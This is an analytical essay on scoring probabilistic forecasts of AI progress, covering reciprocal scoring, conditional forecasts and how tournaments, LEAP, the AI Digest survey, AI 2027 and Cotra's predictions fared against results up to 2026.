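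On a single question, the less accurate forecaster often gets the better score. Suppose the true chance of rapid progress is 28 percent, and one forecaster says 28 percent while another says 14. The second forecaster will score better 72 percent of the time, because rapid progress usually won't happen. A 95 percent chance of ranking the two correctly would require about a hundred independent questions like this one.

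Organisers can get more outcomes to score by asking about earlier dates. Suppose A and B forecast the earlier indicator, the three-week software project by the end of 2027, and agree that its chances are 5, 20 and 60 percent in the three scenarios. Their scenario probabilities then imply an overall chance of about 20 percent for A and 17 percent for B. The organisers can score these forecasts three years before the scenarios resolve.

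However, these two numbers are so close that the result would be weak evidence of who was right. The question also tests two judgements at once, so a forecaster with excellent scenario probabilities could still do badly by misjudging how hard a three-week project is. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes as elusive. Unless the shift arrives before the early questions resolve, people who didn't expect it will score better on them.

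Another way to get more outcomes to score is to split a scenario into separate claims. LEAP's rapid scenario, for example, contains claims about novels, software and cancer cures. If each claim has its own date and probability, a forecaster can get credit for the parts that came true. But the number of correct claims means little by itself, because a forecaster who got 15 out of 20 right may have included ten that were nearly certain. The score should be compared with another, such as the score of someone who extended past trends.

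Separate claims also aren't independent. If twenty of them all depend on AI taking over AI research, they are closer to one outcome than to twenty. Scoring them one at a time also ignores whether they happen together, which is often the point of a scenario. Two forecasters might each give two claims a 50 percent chance, but one thinks that either both will happen or neither will, while the other thinks they are unrelated. The first puts the chance of both happening at 50 percent and the second at 25 percent, yet they would always get the same scores on the separate claims.

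### Who decides which scenario occurred?

When scenarios are too vague for statistics to settle, a vote like the one LEAP plans for 2030 still produces an answer. But panellists who predicted rapid progress in 2025 may be quicker to see it in 2030, so judges who made no forecasts would be a safer choice.

Organisers could also test the descriptions by giving the judges ten invented versions of 2030 and asking each judge to classify them independently. If the judges disagreed about four of the ten, the organisers should rewrite the scenarios before anyone forecasts them. Even clear descriptions can't prevent the judges' standards from changing, because an AI ability that would have amazed a judge in 2025 may seem ordinary by 2030.

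### Forecasts for scenarios that didn't happen

The economists forecast growth for each of the three scenarios, but at most one of those forecasts can be checked against what happened. If progress turns out to be moderate, nobody will know whether rapid progress would have brought growth of 3.5 percent.

The usual solution is to score a conditional forecast only if its condition is met and cancel it otherwise. Forecasters still do best by answering honestly, but they gain less from putting in effort. The economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, so a forecast that assumes it has an 86 percent chance of being cancelled. The forecasts that matter most for a sudden shift are therefore the least likely to be tested. Asking more questions that assume rapid progress doesn't help, because they would all be cancelled together.

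Sometimes a forecast affects whether its own condition is met. Suppose the chance of call-centre job losses is 60 percent if the government does nothing and 30 percent if it starts a retraining programme, and it will start one only if the published forecast is above 40 percent. No published number can then match the true chance, because any forecast above 40 percent lowers the chance to 30 percent and any other forecast leaves it at 60 percent.

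She can avoid the trap by publishing both conditional forecasts, but then only one will be scored. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues, 2023) discusses a related problem, in which people change a situation by trying to influence how others see it. In AI, a forecast of rapid progress could bring it closer by attracting investment.

### Reciprocal scoring

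When the outcome will never be known, organisers can reward forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing people with strong forecasting records into two groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. If she expects the other group to be skilled and to work hard, her best guess at their median should be her best guess at the truth.

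This can fail if everyone expects the others to be lazy. In an example from the paper, three people forecast how many will die in pandemics over the next century, and they win a prize if their answers match. All three could say zero and win without doing any work. But if they know that at least one of them always researches the question properly, they can win only by doing the research too.

The method also discourages people from using private information, which is a more serious problem when forecasting sudden shifts. An employee who has seen an unreleased AI model might believe that rapid progress has a 40 percent chance. If she expects the other group's median to be 4 percent, she scores best by answering 4 percent. Karger, Monrad and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the same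 information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Large teams could therefore find an obscure article in a foreign language, but not a secret kept inside one laboratory.

In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on ten questions that would resolve by the end of the month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups and offered $100 prizes in each. One group competed on forecast accuracy, measured by the Brier score. Another competed on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, the prizes went to people drawn at random.

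On the main measure, people who predicted the panel were about as accurate as people rewarded for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than the control group, which had no reward for accuracy. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group that predicted the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy, but still better than the control group.

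This is good evidence that the reward makes people try harder on short-term questions, but weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring itself. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the set-up was closer to a different method, proxy scoring. The superforecasters could also win money for being accurate about real events. On a question about 2100, neither group would have that link to real outcomes.

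The other study in the paper came closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policy options, assuming the government adopted that option immediately and nothing else changed. The teams didn't communicate, but they ranked the options similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, especially if both teams read the same models and news. The forecasters also predicted deaths without any new policy, and their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but the actual number had reached almost 317,000 by late September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, although the differences were small on average. Reciprocal scoring can show what careful people with the same information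 would conclude, but they can all earn high scores and be wrong if none of them sees a shift coming.

### Accuracy and usefulness

A set of scenarios can improve a decision even if its most likely scenario doesn't happen. Forecaster B thought slow progress was most likely. If the invented ministry had planned for that scenario alone, it would have waited, and rapid progress would have cost it £20 billion. Using all of B's probabilities, the ministry would have found that the small retraining programme costs £2.6 billion on average, compared with £3.8 billion for waiting. It would have started the programme and paid £9 billion when progress turned out to be rapid. A's probabilities lead to the same choice, so A's better score would have made no difference to the ministry.

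Showing that scenarios improve real decisions is harder. Companies that use them may do better because they were already strong and could afford more planning, and a good decision can turn out badly by chance. Derbyshire and colleagues cite a count of 23 ways to build scenarios, few of which anyone has tested for effectiveness.

Most experiments have therefore measured changes in people's judgement. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier experiments, all with students. Students became less confident after using scenarios in one experiment and more confident in another. The third found that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to decide differently when the same choice is worded differently. Participants also rated their own decisions as better, which is weak evidence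 that the decisions improved.

Phadnis and colleagues then ran workshops with transport experts at three American agencies. The experts judged investments such as roads and ports over a 30-year horizon, before and after working with scenarios. Overall, their confidence barely changed. In the workshop at a port, experts who worked through one scenario tended to favour an investment more if it was useful in that scenario and less if it was wasteful. The organisers had assigned the scenarios at random, so a planner who reads only one may be persuaded by it without learning anything about how likely it is.

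At a federal agency, the share of recommendations for the least flexible way of investing fell from 65 to 50 percent after workshop participants worked with several scenarios. Flexibility is valuable if a sudden shift could make a fixed plan obsolete, but it can also cost more or delay urgent work, so the change wasn't necessarily an improvement. The workshops also had no control groups, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect.

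None of these four studies compared scenarios that had probabilities with scenarios that didn't. They offer some support for considering several futures, but none for the claim that assigning them probabilities leads to better decisions.

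## How accurate have AI scenario forecasts been?

The scenarios that economists and the LEAP panel judged will not resolve until 2030, so the current record consists of narrower forecasts, mostly of test scores and revenue. An early set of forecasts with probabilities comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved.

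Four of the forecasts it reports concern tests of AI. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The fourth test is the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The forecasters gave these probabilities to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
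|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios would combine to favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But better language models raised all four scores, so the evidence for the experts is probably closer to the two- to fourfold ratio on a single question.

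The experts were more accurate on AI, but across the resolved questions on all subjects, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Experts also expected more from green technology than superforecasters did, and were too optimistic. They forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts may simply expect a lot from their own fields, which happened to be right for AI.

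Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the medians did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. This is weaker evidence against forecasters' ability to predict sudden shifts than it may seem, because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, and both rules are bound to do well on those.

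In earlier contests, by contrast, forecasters were more accurate than AI experts. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had professional forecasters predict scores on MATH and MMLU. Their combined forecast for MATH in mid-2022 was about 13 percent, and the best system scored 50 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters underestimated progress again in his contest for 2023, and AI experts underestimated it even more. So the tournament is weak evidence that experts are generally better at forecasting AI, but together with these contests it is fairly good evidence that both groups underestimated progress between 2021 and 2025.

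Christiano and Yudkowsky also forecast the olympiad result. In early 2022, Christiano gave AI less than an 8 percent chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 percent. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of about two, which is very little evidence that he is right to expect a sudden takeoff.

### LEAP forecasts overtaken by events

Some of LEAP's forecasts were out of date within weeks. In November and December 2025, the panel predicted the best score an AI would get on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

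The forecast did miss, but by less than "five years early" suggests, because the set contained only 15 problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which added two to that total. A score of five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate of about 15 to 58 percent.

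FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, gives a clearer result. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert expected a best score of 75 percent by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 percent. Only 23 percent of experts expected 90 percent or more. The best score was about 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Epoch AI corrected the test in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of its problems, which may account for some of the late rise but is unlikely to explain most of it.

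The forecast of METR's 80 percent time horizon, the length of task an AI system completes four times out of five, went wrong even faster. LEAP asked about it between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR added an early version of Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

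Two years after the trend break of 2024, the typical expert's forecast still looks like an extension of the old trend. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from the survey's launch, it would have reached about 3.4 hours by the end of December. If it had doubled about every four months, as several groups had estimated by then, it would have reached about six hours.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

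People who already believed in rapid progress did better on test scores. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the coming year, and 421 of them answered. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Measure, end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
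|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

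Forecasters also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise three of its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. OpenAI raised all three, after forecasters had given a 60 percent chance for hacking, 65 percent for acting autonomously and 30 percent for helping to make biological and similar weapons.

The SWE-bench forecast was too high, perhaps because some of the benchmark's tests are faulty. OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59 percent of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 percent. A forecaster who said 88 percent may therefore have predicted AI's programming ability correctly but overestimated how much of it the benchmark could measure.

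The revenue forecast was too low. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was months old, and the true total at the end of 2024 was around $6.4 billion. Respondents expected revenue to grow about 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the old figure explains roughly 40 percent of the error. The rest arose because respondents did not foresee that revenue would grow 4.8 times in one year.

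Survey respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did at least as well as those who expected them sooner, so these forecasters' belief in a near-term transformation doesn't seem to have helped them.

Ajeya Cotra, who built the model based on computation in the brain, came third in the survey. According to Planned Obsolescence, the blog she writes for, she was somewhat too optimistic about test scores and, like the median respondent, much too pessimistic about revenue.

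Her forecasts for 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether a forecast has failed. On 14 January she gave a median of 24 hours for METR's 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be above 15 hours and a 20 percent chance that it would be above 40. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she judged her forecast much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours. She is probably right, but the forecast may never resolve, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and its tasks can't measure systems that are much more capable.

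She also listed ten tasks for 2026, five with an 80 percent chance of AI managing them by the end of the year and five with a 20 percent chance. If her probabilities were right, about five of the ten should happen. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) she scored them on 13 August:

| Field | Task with an 80% chance | Task with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Play a harder game like a top player with 50 hours' practice: not done |
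| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality: not done |
| Making games | Write a simple game with a story: probably done | Write an excellent one with ten hours of play: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the olympiad's hardest problem: done | Write a paper for a top journal: arguable |

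AI had completed three or four of the tasks with more than four months left. Cotra concludes that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected. The count alone doesn't show that her probabilities were wrong, since five of the ten tasks completed by December would match them exactly. She also delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, which scored the birthday party task differently.

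### "What 2026 Looks Like"

A narrative can anticipate changes that nobody has written a survey question about. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of the next five years. More than a year before ChatGPT, it described models that reason in steps, training runs costing $100 million and American limits on chip exports.

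Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls Kokotajlo's account almost entirely right, with some exceptions. He expected export limits in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, three years earlier than he predicted. The wave of AI-written propaganda he expected did not arrive.

The blog's author, Scott Alexander, went on to write *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so he was not a neutral judge. Kokotajlo also gave no probabilities for the separate claims in his 2021 account, so it can't be scored. Judging it fairly would require knowing how surprising each claim was to well-informed people in 2021, and nobody recorded that. It's still an impressive forecast. Both events that Kokotajlo misdated happened sooner than he predicted, while the propaganda he predicted, which depended on how people would use AI, did not appear.

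### AI 2027 and its grade

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median was later, and 2027 was only the single most likely year.

The most likely year for an event can easily differ from the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2026, then 15 percent in 2027, 12 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 8 percent in 2030, with the rest spread over later years or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030, and she expects 2027 to end without AGI, with 77 percent probability. Readers who took the title as the central forecast were therefore testing a claim the authors had not made, though the title encouraged that reading.

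The authors graded the scenario's first year themselves. For each number they had predicted, they compared how fast reality had moved with how fast the scenario had moved, so that 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65 percent. These are some of the parts:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified at 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
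| OpenAI's yearly revenue at $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how one averages. The group first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, and then across them, because seven of its 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated. Different versions of this method gave 58 to 66 percent, while averaging the 15 predictions directly gives more. The scenario runs for 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027, so dividing 33 by the pace shows when its ending would arrive:

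| Method | Pace | End of the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Categories, lowest result | 58% | End of 2029 |
| Headline figure | 65% | Mid-2029 |
| Mean of 15 predictions | 75% | Late 2028 |
| Median of 15 predictions | 84% | Mid-2028 |

The first and last rows are eighteen months apart, even though they use the same evidence. The group expects a somewhat later end than simple division gives, because it thinks computing power and staff will grow more slowly.

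Forecasters who grade themselves also decide what counts as the prediction. METR's 80 percent time horizon rose at 66 percent of the pace on the forecasters' published chart, but that chart contained an error. It rose at 104 percent of the pace on a corrected curve from the same model. Progress was therefore about a third slower than predicted or slightly faster, depending on which curve is used.

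The weakest part of the grade is the estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. In 2025 METR ran a controlled trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. After learning of the result, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate for early 2025, so its new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for the beginning. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the authors attributed the very low grade for this item mostly to that revision rather than to slow growth since. The group also told readers that it wished it had better estimates. Outsiders could not reproduce this part of the grade without accepting the group's own guesses.

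The group's verdict that most of the story's qualitative claims were on pace deserves less weight. Some were easy, such as the description of how companies train a model's behaviour, which the authors concede was already true when they wrote it. Others were vague enough to pass on a generous reading, such as the claim that companies would update their models "frequently". In the group's favour, it published its numbers in a spreadsheet and chose a less flattering average than it could have. In a proper test, outside judges would compare the predictions with the outcomes and grade a simple extension of 2024's trends in the same way.

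The gap later narrowed. Todd cites a 2026 update by the group that put the pace at 70 to 90 percent.

### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared many of these forecasts with 18 months of results. He concludes that AI progressed faster than almost everyone expected. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He says he also underestimated progress. He had forecast a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but AI passed that level in 2025.

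His main claim holds for most of the forecasts he discusses, but some details don't match the original records. He writes that most people expected an 80 percent time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached it in April. METR published the result in May. It was 3.1 hours, which exceeded the public's median forecast but not yet the experts' or the superforecasters'. The superforecasters also expected a slightly longer horizon than the experts did. When LEAP asked when the horizon would reach eight hours, the superforecasters' median was 2028 and the experts' was 2030. Superforecasters underestimated AI more than experts did in the 2022 tournament, but not on every question since.

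In another of his examples, forecasters underestimated how much AI would be used but may have overestimated how fast its use would grow. Most expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent. But LEAP had shown its panel a starting figure of 2 percent for 2024, which Murphy and colleagues note the source later revised to about 4.1 percent. The panel therefore expected usage to double, whereas it rose by about 40 percent if the later figures are comparable.

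Todd's case is stronger on revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd says they had reached $100 billion by July. News reports that summer were consistent with his figure, putting Anthropic at more than $65 billion at the end of July and OpenAI at more than $40 billion in mid-August, although the Anthropic report relied on a single unnamed source. Even *AI 2027* projected only $38 billion for the largest company by September.

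The most dramatic miss in Todd's account is still unconfirmed. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. LEAP's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Todd himself gave a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. If the solution is correct, all of these forecasts were badly wrong, but Todd accepts that checking it could take years, so forecasters shouldn't count the question as resolved yet.

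His choice of forecasts also matters, because he draws mainly on LEAP, where most medians were too low. The phrase "almost everyone" leaves out a small group who expected rapid progress. The AI Digest survey's forecasts of test scores were nearly correct, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most of its measures.

### Dates that came too early

Todd suggests that what company leaders promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. That may be a fair rule for short-range claims about their own products, but it fails for bigger predictions. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020, but the company only began a small service in 2025. In April 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than the smartest person within two years, but few people would say that had happened by April 2026.

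Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but gives that prediction only about a 6 percent chance of coming true. Murphy and colleagues found that leaders of the main laboratories had named dates between 2026 and 2029 for AI at or above human level. Most of those dates haven't arrived.

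Crowd forecasts have also been too early. In March 2023, just after GPT-4's release, the median Metaculus forecast put "weakly general AI" about two years away and a more demanding kind of general AI about ten years away. By July 2026, the first forecast had slipped to August 2028, while the second had barely moved and stood at October 2032. Part of the slip comes from the conditions of the "weakly general AI" question. A single system has to meet all of them, including a demanding conversation test modelled on a contest that no longer takes place, so AI may have most of the required abilities long before anyone runs the tests.

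Metaculus forecasters have also been right to expect a delay. In Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) solve ≥ 40% of FrontierMath questions* (2025), 14 people gave an 18 percent chance that a model would do this by 15 May 2025. None had by then, but one did by the end of the year.

### Did the errors concern capability or deployment?

Forecasts of AI test scores were mostly too low, except among people who already expected fast progress. Even those people underestimated revenue, a measure of deployment. These results support only the first part of a common view, that AI's abilities grow as fast as optimists expect but its usefulness grows as slowly as sceptics expect.

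Effects on society at large were closer to what the sceptics expected. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Public concern about technology rose less than the AI Digest readers expected. Cotra thinks AI has every component it needs to plan a birthday party, but she hasn't seen it do so. So the errors depend more on who has to act than on whether a forecast concerns capability or deployment. A software company can buy a better coding agent in an afternoon, and the seller's revenue rises at once, but GDP changes only after many firms have reorganised their work.

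### Did anyone foresee the trend break?

None of the surveys and tournaments above included a question before April 2024 about whether the pace of AI progress would change, so they produced no scored forecasts of the break, only indirect evidence. Olympiad gold by 2025 probably required something like the reasoning models behind the break, and superforecasters gave gold a 2.3 percent chance. If they had thought a break was 20 percent likely and would give AI a 30 percent chance of gold, they should have put gold at 6 percent or more. The experts' 8.6 percent is consistent with that view, but also with never having considered a break.

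"What 2026 Looks Like" came closer in substance because it described models that would improve by reasoning for longer, but it gave no probability for this. The break in the trend did not cause all the errors. Steinhardt's forecasters had been too low on MATH two years earlier, and GPT-4 scored 86 percent on MMLU in March 2023, when progress was still on the slower trend.

Forecasters were slow to trust the faster pace even after the break. In early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether it would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new. That was sensible with only a few months of data. He would be wrong whichever trend continued, but by less than if he had chosen the wrong one. LEAP's forecasts from spring 2026 are harder to defend, because by then the faster pace had lasted two years.

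### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems haven't yet shown that they can forecast AI progress better than people, though they might eventually. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from eight disciplines. The best model correctly picked which of four technical routes would lead to an advance 79 percent of the time. But all six were close to chance at predicting whether an advance would happen by a given date, and did worse than a rule that always answered no. Their predicted dates were on average 5 to 36 months too late.

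The lateness resembles the human errors, but the test exaggerates it by including only advances that had happened by March 2026. A forecaster who thought each advance might take anywhere from one to ten years would look too late on average, because the advances that took ten years aren't in the set. The yes-or-no results are more troubling, since those questions also included altered claims that were false.

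*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, finds that professional forecasters still outperform individual AI systems on general questions about current events. Most of the winning systems in one contest averaged several forecasts, which also worked well in the 2022 tournament.

### How many independent tests are there?

The tournament, LEAP, the AI Digest survey, *AI 2027* and Cotra's list contain about forty numerical or yes-or-no forecasts that have resolved or nearly resolved. Many cover the same topics. FrontierMath appears in two of the five sources, METR's time horizons in three and company revenue in two. Most of the rest depend on the same improvements in language models.

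A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n forecasts have errors with a correlation of r between each pair, they say as much about the average error as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts would. With forty forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. With a correlation of 0.2 it is between four and five. The true correlation is unknown, but either figure is far too small to establish how often a 10 percent forecast about AI comes true. In RAND's review, Sarma and colleagues likewise list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

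There is even less evidence on forecasts of sudden shifts. One trend break, in 2024, is well documented, and a possible second one, at Anthropic, is too recent to judge. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent.
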